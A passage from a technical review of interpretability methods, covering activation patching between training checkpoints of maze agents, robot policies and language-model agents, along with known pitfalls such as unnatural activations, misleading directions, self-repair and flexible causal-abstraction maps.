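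|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

After both stages, the red cross has a value of 1.43 and the red diamond 1.67. The calculation therefore predicts that the agent will slightly prefer the diamond, its old target, even though its latest training rewarded only the cross. The second-stage mazes could not have revealed this preference because they contained no diamonds.

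The full model, fitted to all 298 agents, predicted the favoured object in 87.7% of clear cases. Accuracy was 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87.1% for a version that left out the order of the stages. Earlier training evidently matters a lot, although its order matters less overall. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, so individual cases are less reliable than the averages.

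### What the choices leave open

The ten numbers in $w$ belong to a model of the agents' choices, not to the agents' networks, which have 4.8 million weights. Even if the model fits the choices well, that doesn't show that any activations in the networks represent the value of red.

A simple habit such as "go up and right" is unlikely to explain the persistent preferences, because the agent and the objects appeared in random places. There are at least two other possible explanations for the agent that still goes to blue diamonds. It may have kept its old target alongside the new one, with some activations determining which takes priority. Or its early layers may still respond strongly to blue and to diamonds, while its later layers steer towards whatever produces the strongest response. The colour-versus-shape study raised this second possibility for agents with only one stage of training.

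When an agent stops pursuing an object, its behaviour is equally ambiguous, since it may no longer detect the object or may detect it and walk past. A test in a maze with only the old target, like the one suggested earlier for the red line, can show that the network still detects the object. But if the retrained agent wanders until time runs out, the test doesn't show which explanation is correct.

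### Swapping activations between checkpoints

*Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes ordinary patching, which runs one network on two inputs, from cross-model patching, which runs two networks on the same input. Patching between checkpoints is cross-model, so any difference between the recorded activations must come from the weights.

Suppose one checkpoint comes from the end of training on blue diamonds and the other from the end of further training on red crosses. The comparison could go as follows:

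1. Draw mazes that contain both objects, with the first step towards one different from the first step towards the other. Keep those in which the old checkpoint goes to the diamond and the new one goes to the cross. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule, requiring different best moves in the two cases and an agent that gets both right.
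2. Run both checkpoints on the same picture and record the same layer in each.
3. Patch each checkpoint's activations back into itself. The output should not change at all, and if it does, there is a fault in the code.
4. Patch the new activations into the old checkpoint, and the old ones into the new checkpoint. Calculate the mediated share in each direction.
5. Repeat the patches in mazes where both objects lie in the same direction. The agent should still take the first step that both checkpoints favour. If it doesn't, the swap itself is disrupting the network.
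6. Average the difference between the new and old activations over many mazes. Add this shift to the old checkpoint and subtract it from the new one, in mazes that did not contribute to the average.

The last step uses an average because subtracting the difference for a single picture would restore the old activations, as with the cheese vector at the starting square, and so repeat the reverse patch. An average over mazes with randomly placed objects, and over all positions in each channel, contains no information about where the diamond is in a new maze. If subtracting it still sends the agent to the diamond by whatever route the walls allow, the network must be supplying the location itself, and the shift probably affects which object takes priority. It might do so by altering how strongly the network detects each colour, so the comparison with edited pictures is still necessary. If the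 shift instead makes the agent go left in every maze, it encodes a habit.

### Why patching a whole layer may now do nothing

Patching a whole layer can fully reproduce the donor's behaviour within one network, but often doesn't between checkpoints, because the later layers have changed too. Suppose further training changes only how the second half of the network uses the marks for crosses and diamonds. The activations halfway through are then identical in both checkpoints, so patching them has no effect, even though the agent now has a new destination.

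A researcher therefore needs all four combinations of earlier and later layers. Let $Y(i,j)$ be the log-odds of stepping towards the new target when the earlier layers come from checkpoint $i$ and the later layers from checkpoint $j$. Replacing the later layers has one effect after the old earlier layers and may have another after the new ones:

$$\Delta_{\text{old}}=Y(\text{old},\text{new})-Y(\text{old},\text{old}),\qquad \Delta_{\text{new}}=Y(\text{new},\text{new})-Y(\text{new},\text{old})$$

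Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, made this comparison on language models, measuring the difference between the scores of two candidate words. In a model trained further on mathematics, the later layers raised the score of the model's preferred word relative to the other by 3.43 when they followed the original model's earlier layers, and by 3.28 when they followed the model's own. Their effect therefore depended little on whether the earlier layers had changed too. In five models trained to follow instructions, the average effect was 0.76 after the original earlier layers and 2.44 after the models' own, so it depended heavily on changes in the earlier layers.

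Models that behave the same way can divide the computation differently between their layers. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers, with one model in each pair getting its formatting instructions in ordinary English and the other in made-up codes. Learning the codes made the later layers depend far more on the changed earlier layers. So even if a retrained maze agent differs mainly in its early layers, more than its perception may have changed.

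*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a further reason for caution. It compares checkpoints from successive stages of training in language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In two models, the weights responsible for the change in judgement were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, however, the activations for the question that followed the text carried the changed judgement, and those for the text itself did not. The early weights had changed how the models used the text when answering. In one of the two models, the activations for the text did contribute in layers before the middle, so its representation of the text may also have changed.

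Other work on language models gives some reason to expect that patching could transfer a changed goal. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) copies a retrained model's stored activations for the prompt into the original model. This was enough to reproduce the learned conventions and dispositions it tested, while new capabilities mostly required the new weights as well. A preference for red crosses seems closer to a disposition than a capability, since the old agent can already get through a maze. But a maze agent without memory has no stored prompt activations, so the analogy is loose.

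### The same channel in two networks

Patching is valid only if a channel means the same thing in both networks. There is no reason to expect this if they were trained from different random weights. One network may mark the target in channel 55 and the other in channel 12, so copying channel 55 across would insert meaningless activations.

Layers taken from separately trained agents can work poorly together. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) trained agents separately on a car racing game and joined the convolutional layers of one to the remaining layers of another. Even when both agents had learned the same task with the same green background, the combined network scored only 175 on average, with a standard deviation of 304.

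They then fitted a translation between the two sets of activations. They collected pairs of pictures showing the same situation to each agent, and found the matrix $R$ and vector $b$ that best convert one agent's activations into the other's:

$$h_{\text{second}}\approx R\,h_{\text{first}}+b$$

With this translation, the average score rose to 822 (standard deviation 62). The method worked much less well in a spacecraft-landing game, where Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that even small translation errors cause crashes. So when a patch between separately trained agents fails, the cause may be the translation rather than either agent's goal.

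Retraining a copy avoids much of the problem, because each channel starts with the same meaning in both networks, though training can change it. Zhou tested whether the meanings stayed the same by fitting a rotation between the activations of original and retrained language models. Applying the rotation barely changed the average dependence between earlier and later layers, from 1.609 to 1.615.

*RL's Razor* (2025) also provides evidence that reinforcement learning tends to preserve a language model's representations. It reports a similarity of 0.94 between models before and after such training, on a scale where 1 means identical, whereas training on example answers changed the representations more. This kind of measure compares which inputs have similar representations in each model, so shuffling the channels would not lower it, and a high score can't establish that channel 55 still represents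 what it did before training.

Brown and Young's retrained agents began as copies of trained agents, so each can be compared with its own earlier checkpoint. Comparing one with an agent trained only on red crosses, starting from different random weights, would be much harder. But the second stage of training was as long as the first, so a researcher should still test whether the layers of the two checkpoints match. One way is to connect the retrained agent's earlier layers to the original's later layers, run the combined network in mazes with a target that both checkpoints pursue, and see whether it still finds the target.

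If it doesn't, a fitted translation may help, but it can also erase the change being studied. Suppose a researcher fits the translation on mazes where the old agent always heads for the diamond and the new one for the cross. The best translation may then convert "go to the cross" into "go to the diamond", and the patched agent will behave as if nothing had changed. To reduce this risk, the researcher can fit the translation only on mazes where both agents head for the same place, then test it on the others.

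The old checkpoint's later layers may be unable to use the new checkpoint's activations. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by patching activations from one checkpoint into another twice, first from a run on the same arithmetic problem and then from a run with one critical digit carried differently. Subtracting one effect from the other removes the disruption caused by patching between checkpoints, since both patches include it. In a maze, the two runs supplying the activations would use pictures that differ only in the position of the cross.

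### Adding the learned shift to a robot policy

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) tried the last step of the procedure, adding a shift produced by training, on policies that control a simulated robot using camera images and a written instruction (*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*). The policies had first learned from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning had then improved their success rates.

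The main policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, starts each short sequence of movements as random noise and refines it in a few steps. At each step, small modules adjust the activations $h$ in every layer using a scale $s$ and a shift $b$:

$$z=(1+s)\odot\text{RMS}(h)+b$$

Here $\text{RMS}(h)$ is a normalised version of the activations. The modules also output a third vector, the gate, which controls how much each layer contributes. All three vectors depend only on which refinement step the policy has reached, not on the image, the instruction or the robot's progress.

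Oh and colleagues subtracted the old shift from the shift that reinforcement learning produced, then added the difference throughout the layers of the original policy, from before reinforcement learning. They tried four strengths, from half to double. The table lists success rates for the original policy, the retrained policy and the edited original, along with the share of the improvement that the edit recovered.

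| Task set | Before | After | Edited, full strength | Share, full strength | Share, best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 82.8% | 93.6% | 84.4% | 14.8% | 50.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 95.4% | 99.2% | 97.6% | 57.9% | 89.5% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.0% | 96.6% | 92.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| ManiSkill | 42.2% | 89.1% | 55.3% | 27.9% | 46.1% |
| MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.2% | 59.4% | 62.9% | 62.9% |

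Oh and colleagues report the shares at whichever strength worked best. These are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of four results, and a strength of 2 adds twice the change that training made. The shares at full strength are closer to the mediated share defined earlier. This experiment also had no comparison with random vectors. But in a separate test on the retrained policies, steering along the learned shift raised success by 2 to 4 percentage points, while random directions raised it by at most half a point.

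In $\pi_{0.5}$, the modules output only the scale, shift and gate, so swapping them between checkpoints amounts to patching those three vectors. Averaged over the three LIBERO sets, putting the retrained modules into the original policy recovered 84% of the gain, and putting the original modules into the retrained policy removed 68% of it. The three vectors therefore mediate much of the improvement.

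### Why better performance is not a new goal

The improvement is that the robot completes more of the instructed tasks. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for following the instruction, which the demonstrations had already taught it to do. If the original policy reached for the right bowl but dropped it, a shift that steadied its grip would raise the success rate without changing what it was trying to pick up. None of the tests made the robot choose between an old target and a new one.

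Another result points to competence. Oh and colleagues measured how far the policies' activations lay along the learned shifts and used this to predict which attempts would succeed. On unseen LIBERO-Spatial tasks, the predictor scored a successful attempt by the original policy above a failed one 99.6% of the time. The policy's activations therefore already differed between good and bad attempts before reinforcement learning, and the shifts follow that difference.

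The shift could still reflect a change in goal even though it is the same for every image. A fixed vector can't encode the location of a bowl, but it could make the later layers favour bowls over plates wherever they are, just as the averaged shift in the maze could favour crosses over diamonds. The experiments don't test this because training never gave the policy a reason to change its preference.

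A researcher could train the robot further, rewarding it for picking up the bowl even when the instruction names the plate. They would then subtract the resulting shift in activations while the robot worked at new tables, with the two objects in different places. If the robot went back to picking up plates as reliably as it did before the extra training, the shift would be mediating its choice of object. If it kept reaching for bowls but dropped more of them, the shift would mainly be contributing to its skill at handling objects.

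## Patching the goal in a language-model agent and a robot policy

Oh and colleagues did not give the old and new versions of their robot policy different targets. Two other studies from 2026 used donor runs with a different target and tried to transfer that target to the recipient by patching. One patched a language model that moves through a grid, and the other patched a robot policy that chooses between coloured blocks. Neither study established that patching transferred a goal. In the language model, patching one layer had no effect, and patching all layers had a trivial effect. In the robot policy, the patch changed the movements but did not clearly direct them towards the donor's target.

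### How the grid experiment chose its cases

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model receives the whole grid as text, with one token (a unit of text) for each square, and an instruction to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. For each move, it writes some reasoning and then names one of four directions. Probes had located the goal from the model's activations to within two squares on average, and the patching experiment tested whether the model uses this information.

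The researchers took seven-by-seven grids and made a second version of each by moving either the agent or the goal. They kept a pair only if the two versions had no best move in common, so a patch that carried over the relevant information would have to change the action. The unpatched model also had to choose a best move in both versions, because otherwise a failed patch might only reflect poor navigation.

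They patched activations at four places in the text:

- all the tokens of the grid
- only the squares that differed between the two versions
- the last tokens before the reasoning
- the tokens that mark the end of the reasoning

At each place, they patched in both directions, replacing the activations in layer 7, 15 or 23, or in all layers at once. Patching a single layer changed the action in 0 of 456 runs. According to the appendix, patching all layers always changed the action, but the main text limits this result to the grid tokens and the token just before the action. In a control where the best move should stay the same, the action stayed the same in all 144 runs.

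### Why patching all layers locates nothing

Patching all layers has the same flaw as patching the donor's whole picture or its final action scores into the maze network. In a language model of this kind, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a researcher replaces the activations of every grid token in every layer and the model then writes new reasoning, the later tokens get all their information about the grid from the donor, as if the donor's grid had been in the prompt.

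Patching all layers at the token just before the action simply copies the donor's answer, because the last layer's activations at that token determine the next word.

The control shows that patching doesn't disrupt the model when both runs require the same move. For single layers this is weak evidence, because a patch that never changes the action passes the control automatically.

### What 0 of 456 leaves open

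Four places, three layers and two directions make 24 combinations. If every pair of grids was tested with all 24, the 456 runs came from only 19 pairs.

Some of the runs could not have succeeded. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so layer 23 is the last if the study counts from zero. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), a study of state tracking in language-model agents, points out that activations in the last layer affect only the prediction made at the same token. A layer-23 patch on the grid tokens therefore can't change the action, whatever those tokens contain. A layer-23 patch on the token just before the action would almost certainly change the action, so the single-layer runs probably didn't include one.

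The patches at layers 7 and 15 were more likely to work, but later tokens could already have taken in information about the old grid in the layers before the patch. Information also moves to later tokens as it passes through the layers. In a simple sentence-completion task, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that the most effective token to patch shifted from the sentence's subject in early layers to the final token in late ones. Patching at only three layers may miss the layer where the information moves, and later layers may compensate for a patch. In the maze network, by contrast, copying eleven channels in one layer was often enough to redirect the mouse.

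The experiment also counted a patch as successful only if it changed the chosen action. After reasoning, the model gives that action a probability close to 1, so the study does not use these probabilities to measure uncertainty. If a patch lowered the probability from 0.999 to 0.8, the log-odds would fall from 6.9 to 1.4, which is a large effect, but the run would still count as a failure.

The researchers conclude that no single layer they tested holds the information behind the action, and that this information is probably distributed across layers. That is plausible, but the information could also be more localized, somewhere they didn't patch.

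### The untested reasoning tokens

The most obvious omission is that the researchers patched the tokens before and after the model's reasoning but not the reasoning itself. If the model writes in its reasoning that the goal is on the left, its answer can depend more on that sentence than on the grid.

Some of the same researchers later tested the same model's reasoning tokens in a nine-by-nine grid with a key and a locked door. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the prompt from one decision (the recipient) with reasoning text from another (the donor), then made the model name a move immediately. In 396 mismatched pairs, the model gave the donor's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they copied, and the recipient's move 0.13 to 0.17.

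Patching activations worked less well. Replacing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens produced the donor's move in 20.8% of pairs at the best layer. A steering vector for the intended move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random vector. The model's preferred move typically settles about halfway through the reasoning, so hundreds of earlier tokens may still carry the recipient's decision after the patch. Okcu and colleagues therefore don't claim that the information in those 12 tokens goes unused.

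The success of the copied text isn't evidence of a transferred goal either, because the text may name the move. In another test, the researchers added one sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model switched in 62.5% of cases, even when it had given the action it would otherwise have taken a probability of at least 0.95. Such a sentence only tells the model which move to make. A better test would be to insert only the goal's coordinates and check whether the model finds its way there in grids with different walls.

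A more basic problem is that the donor and recipient in the original experiment had the same instruction, to reach G, so no patch between them could have transplanted a different goal. A successful patch would have changed the model's representation of G's location or its own, much like moving the cheese in the maze. Transferring a different goal requires a donor with the same scene but a different instruction.

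### Replacing a robot policy's forecast

The robot study has donors of that kind. In *MANIPSCOPE*, a benchmark for whether robots follow instructions, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined Motus, a policy that controls two simulated arms. Motus takes camera images, the arms' positions and a written instruction, and jointly predicts eight frames of video and 16 commands for the joints. The task was to pick up either the red or the blue block from a table that also held a green one. They combined 20 starting configurations with two instructions and two layouts (the original and one with the red and blue blocks swapped), for a total of 80 conditions.

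The forecast is a reasonable place to look for a goal. In 77 conditions, Li and colleagues could tell which block the gripper was approaching in the last predicted frame, and the robot later touched that block first every time. In 46 of these conditions, it was the wrong block. But the forecast and the action could agree because both depend on something else, such as a tendency to go for red blocks.

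To test whether the forecast influences the action, the researchers ran Motus with the other instruction but the same images, arm positions and random noise. They recorded its representation of the near future and inserted it into the original run, at the points where the action-producing part of the network takes in information about the future. They did this in all 30 layers and at all ten steps in which Motus refines its prediction.

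### Two measures of the effect

The first measure is how much the joint commands change. Let $q_k^{(0)}$ be the twelve arm-joint angles in command $k$ without the patch, and $q_k^{(m)}$ the angles with it. The change is the root mean square difference:

$$\text{command change}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{16\cdot 12}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\big\lVert q_k^{(m)}-q_k^{(0)}\big\rVert^2}$$

It can't be negative, and it is the same whether the arm turns towards the donor's block or away from it.

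The second measure is the change in preference for the donor's goal. The researchers calculate where each command would put the two grippers. Let $D_{\text{rec}}(q)$ be the distance from the block named in the recipient's instruction to the nearer gripper, and $D_{\text{don}}(q)$ the same for the block named in the donor's. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{pref}}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\Big[\big(D_{\text{rec}}-D_{\text{don}}\big)(q_k^{(m)})-\big(D_{\text{rec}}-D_{\text{don}}\big)(q_k^{(0)})\Big]$$

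Suppose the nearest gripper is 200 mm from the recipient's block and 240 mm from the donor's. If the patch changes these distances to 206 and 238 mm, the first distance minus the second goes from −40 to −32 mm, a shift of 8 mm towards the donor's goal. Distances of 215 and 245 mm would give a shift of 10 mm, even though the gripper would be further from both blocks than before the patch. A positive value therefore shows only that the gripper's distance to the donor's block fell relative to its distance to the recipient's.

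| What the researchers replaced | Command change (rad) | Change in preference for the donor's goal (mm) | 95% interval (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole instruction | 0.096 | 2.529 | 0.734 to 5.339 |
| Representation of the near future | 0.030 | 0.560 | −0.019 to 1.299 |
| Representation of the current video | 0.007 | 0.157 | 0.017 to 0.347 |
| "Understanding" representation, with the edit scaled to the size of the near-future one | 0.080 | 1.330 | −1.560 to 4.050 |
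| Near future, scrambled but equally large | 0.003 | 0.048 | −0.041 to 0.162 |

### Sensitive actions, but no established transfer

Replacing the representation of the near future changed the robot's commands by 0.030 rad (about 1.7 degrees), ten times as much as a scrambled replacement of the same size. The action is therefore sensitive to the content of this representation. Goal transfer also requires the change to direct the robot towards the donor's target. The average shift towards that target was 0.560 mm, but its interval includes zero, so Li and colleagues say that the experiment does not establish transfer.

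The result doesn't rule out transfer, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it does. The upper end of the interval, about 1.3 mm, is half the effect of changing the whole instruction, so the data are consistent with no transfer or a substantial amount. The 80 conditions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because four come from each starting configuration and tend to resemble each other. Li and colleagues account for this by resampling whole configurations to calculate the interval.

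Replacing the representation of the current video had a smaller effect, 0.157 mm, but its interval lies just above zero. Because zero is not a sharp dividing line, this does not show that the representation of the present carries the goal and that of the future does not.

The greater problem is that Motus rarely had a second goal to transfer. It touched the same colour under both instructions in 38 of 40 pairs, so the donor and recipient were usually heading for the same block, and even a perfect patch would not have changed the robot's target. The forecasts clearly showed different targets in only two comparisons, both from one starting configuration. In those two, the preference moved 4.4 mm away from the block in the donor's forecast, but two related cases are too few to support any conclusion.

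The selection rule from the grid experiment would have excluded every pair in which the policy failed to follow the instruction in either run. Motus followed both instructions in only one pair of 40, so almost none would have remained. The policy $\pi_{0.5}$ followed both in 29, which makes it a better subject for a goal transplant, although researchers would have to patch something other than a video forecast.

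Li and colleagues also compared only the predicted commands and never ran the robot with the patch in place. The robot first touched a block after these 16 commands, so a small early shift might lead to a different choice or disappear as new images arrive.

### Scoring the direction of an effect

Judging a patch by the size of its effect can be badly misleading, because a large effect may not move the action towards the intended one. *STAGE* (2026) reports a preliminary test on the robot policy OpenVLA, using activations from runs with a different target. On average, the patch moved the action by 1.135 units, which is 88% of the 1.290 units between the original action and the action for the other target. But the patched action was 1.344 units from the action for the other target, slightly further than the original action was, and the patch moved towards that action in only 37 of 100 examples.

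A patch that transfers the donor's goal must move the agent in the donor's direction, but a patch can also do this by copying the donor's movements without its goal. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded activations while $\pi_{0.5}$ carried out one task and inserted them at every step of another. They patched two of the last layers of the part that generates movements. In simulation, the robot followed the donor's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a real arm, the robot did the donor's task in 26 of 26 trials when they patched from one task to the other, and in 18 of 26 when they patched the opposite way. Random vectors of the same size produced the donor's task in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 trials, respectively.

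Then they moved the donor's object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. The unpatched arm went to the object's new position, but the patched arm went to the old one in all 50 trials, where it closed on nothing or picked up the wrong block if one was there. The patch had therefore transferred a path to fixed coordinates.

Grant and colleagues found better evidence for a goal in the part of the policies that processes images and instructions. When the instruction was removed, editing the activations there restored the choice of task in four of five policy designs, while edits taken from the wrong task did not. Moving the object after such an edit would be a fair test of whether the goal had transferred, since a robot that had acquired the goal should reach for the object in its new place.

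## Ways an intervention can mislead

Moving one block was enough to show that the patched robot arm was following a path to fixed coordinates. Other faults in an intervention are harder to notice, because the agent can behave exactly as the researcher hoped, or not change its behaviour at all. Researchers have studied these faults mainly in language models and toy networks, so applying their findings to policy networks requires some care.

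### Activations that no observation produces

An edited layer often holds a combination of numbers that the network never computes on its own. Suppose two activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. One run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the second number from the second run into the first gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that patching individual activations will eventually produce values outside the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the activations' axes. They also found that three common intervention methods moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution.

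A difference between the altered activations and those the network normally produces is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant, Han and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that adds the outputs of three units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive. The steering vector is the average activation for class A minus the average for class B.

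| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, with the vector added | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, with the vector added | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector turns both B examples into A, but it changes the first one through unit 3, which no ordinary input activates. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the network normally recognises A. Moving the edited activations back into the normal range for A reverses the change of class.

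Such an edit can also have side effects that appear only in some situations. In an extended version of the toy network, the network classifies the edited input as A when a background signal is weak, but as a third class when the signal is somewhat stronger. The unedited network would not choose that third class at that signal level. Similarly, an edit that seems to have no side effects in one kind of maze could have them in another.

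Random noise is especially risky. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the key words in a language model's input with swapping those words for similar ones. When they looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise. In a smaller model, noise made a component that normally helps with the task look harmful. They recommend swapping words. The equivalent for the mouse is to take activations from another maze.

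Even an ordinary donor maze can produce an unnatural mixture of activations. In the resampling test by Mini and colleagues, the eleven cheese channels carried some information about the donor's walls, while the other 117 channels still encoded the recipient's walls, a combination that no single maze produces. This mismatch may explain some of the 11% of cases in which the mouse's most probable action changed although the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

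The Heist author compared single edited activations in a policy network with their channel's normal range. This check can miss abnormal combinations. For example, the pair (1, 1) would pass if each activation is sometimes 1, even if both are never 1 in the same run. A better test measures the distance from the whole layer's edited activations to the nearest set of activations from several thousand ordinary runs, then compares it with the same distance for a new ordinary run.

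### Waking a dormant pathway

Researchers sometimes patch a direction, a weighted combination of activations, instead of whole channels. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, the patch replaces only the part of the recipient's activations that lies along it:

$$h\leftarrow h(x_r)+\big[(h(x_d)-h(x_r))\cdot v\big]\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can appear to find a representation that the network doesn't use. Their toy network has three hidden units. Suppose its input $x$ is the horizontal position of a target, and its output is the position the agent steers towards:

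$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad \text{output}=2h_2+h_3=x$$

Unit 1 encodes the target's position, but no later computation uses it. Unit 2 is always zero, although the output would change if it were not. In normal operation, the output depends only on unit 3. The recipient has the target at 1, and the donor has it at 5.

| Patched part | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
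| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching unit 1, unit 2 or both has no effect, but patching the direction that combines them works perfectly. The difference in unit 1 determines how far the patch moves the activations along that direction, and this movement pushes unit 2 away from zero.

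Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to", where the right name is Mary. In a layer that contributes little to this task, they searched for the direction that most favoured the wrong name when patched. Patching it reduced the right name's lead by 46.7% on average. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer have no effect on the next step in the network, and when the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in them, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the lead. By contrast, a direction in the model's main stream of activations, which all layers read from and write to, kept nearly all its effect in a similar test.

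Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects unit 3, even though the network uses that unit to compute its output. Removing the ignored part of unit 3's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. But the formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. After rescaling, the patch gives hidden units of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so unit 3 passes. In a footnote, they expect rescaling to make the loss of effect larger, but here it removes the loss.

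The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because what is left of it points the same way. So the test can't distinguish the two in the toy network, where the output depends on only one direction. This matters for policy networks because the step that computes the mouse's five action scores also depends on very few directions. The test is more informative further from the output.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider the effect meaningful because several components of that strength could together change the answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. This is good evidence that a patch along an optimised direction can succeed without revealing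 anything the layer learned.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and say such directions reflect how networks distribute information. In practice, a test of an agent's goal needs to show whether the pathway operates without patching.

Copying whole channels, as in the maze experiments, avoids this problem because every patched activation takes a value from a real run. The Sokoban edits are more vulnerable to it. Taufeeque and colleagues adjusted activations until a probe gave a chosen score, and the probe may depend on activations that later layers don't use. Comparing such an edit with a patch of the whole layer at the same square would be a useful check.

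### Later layers that compensate for an ablation

An ablation can have little effect even if the component matters, because other parts of the network can compensate for its absence. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in Chinchilla 7B, a language model in which removing one attention layer increased the effect of another. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected of causing this compensation.

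*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that, in several model families, later components compensate when a single attention head is ablated. The compensation was usually partial and varied a lot between prompts, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. An ablation can therefore make a component look unimportant, or even make a helpful one look harmful.

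"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" identifies two mechanisms that can partly compensate for the removal of an attention head. The first is normalisation, which rescales activations according to their overall size. Suppose two components contribute 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions, and the network divides both by their combined length, 5. If the next step adds the results, it gets 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Removing the first component reduces the length to 4, so the second now contributes 1.0 instead of 0.8. The total falls by only 0.4, although the missing component had contributed 0.6. The second mechanism involves neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. They cancel less when the head is removed, which offsets some of the loss.

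Compensation differs from redundancy, in which components carry the same information whether or not one is missing, as the cheese channels do. To tell the two apart, a researcher can hold the later components at their values from the unablated run. If the ablation then has a larger effect, those components had been compensating. If it doesn't, the information may have had another route from the start. Holding components fixed can itself create an unnatural mixture of activations, so the researcher should also hold them fixed without the ablation and check that nothing changes.

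These results come from language models, but $\pi_{0.5}$, the robot policy that Oh and colleagues edited, also normalises its activations, so the first mechanism could operate there too. Policies can also recover over time. The Sokoban agent usually returned to a better plan once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a bad one. The maze mouse has no memory, so it computes its activations from scratch at each step. A brief edit that leaves the final destination unchanged therefore shows little about whether the edited activations matter, so researchers should also record the action at the edited step.

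### Several accounts that fit every patch

The results of a set of patches may perfectly match a researcher's account of the network without showing that the account is correct. In causal abstraction, a framework for testing such accounts, the researcher proposes a simple algorithm with variables such as "target position", and a map that translates the network's activations into those variables. The account passes the test if changing a variable through the map always has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

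The result depends on how flexible the map is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm.

An invented agent shows how this can happen. It goes left if exactly one of two lamps is on, and otherwise goes right. One layer stores only the states of the lamps, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and later layers work out the direction. A researcher claims that the layer already stores a goal $g$, which is 1 for left and 0 for right, and defines the map like this:

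| Stored lamps $(a,b)$ | Goal $g$ | Remainder $r=a$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

To give a recipient with both lamps on the goal "left", the researcher keeps $r=1$, sets $g=1$ and translates these values back into activations. The layer now holds (1, 0), and the agent goes left. The intervention works for every donor and recipient, but the map has done the calculation that the later layers normally do. Checking for unnatural activations wouldn't reveal the problem, because every patched state also occurs when the network runs without intervention.

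Requiring a linear map would rule out this account, because a linear map can only form weighted sums of activations, and no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates the two goals. But networks may store some variables in ways a linear map would miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but notes that no non-linear causal variable is known in a pretrained large language model.

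The maze and Sokoban studies mostly copied channels or added a single vector per square, so their maps had little capacity to perform the network's computation themselves. A researcher who uses a more flexible map should fit it on some layouts and test it on others. Fitting the same map to an untrained network is also a useful check, because any success there would have to come from the map.

Even a simple map can't separate a perceived position from a destination if both predict the same result for every patch.

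### Steering vectors that work on average and reverse in some cases

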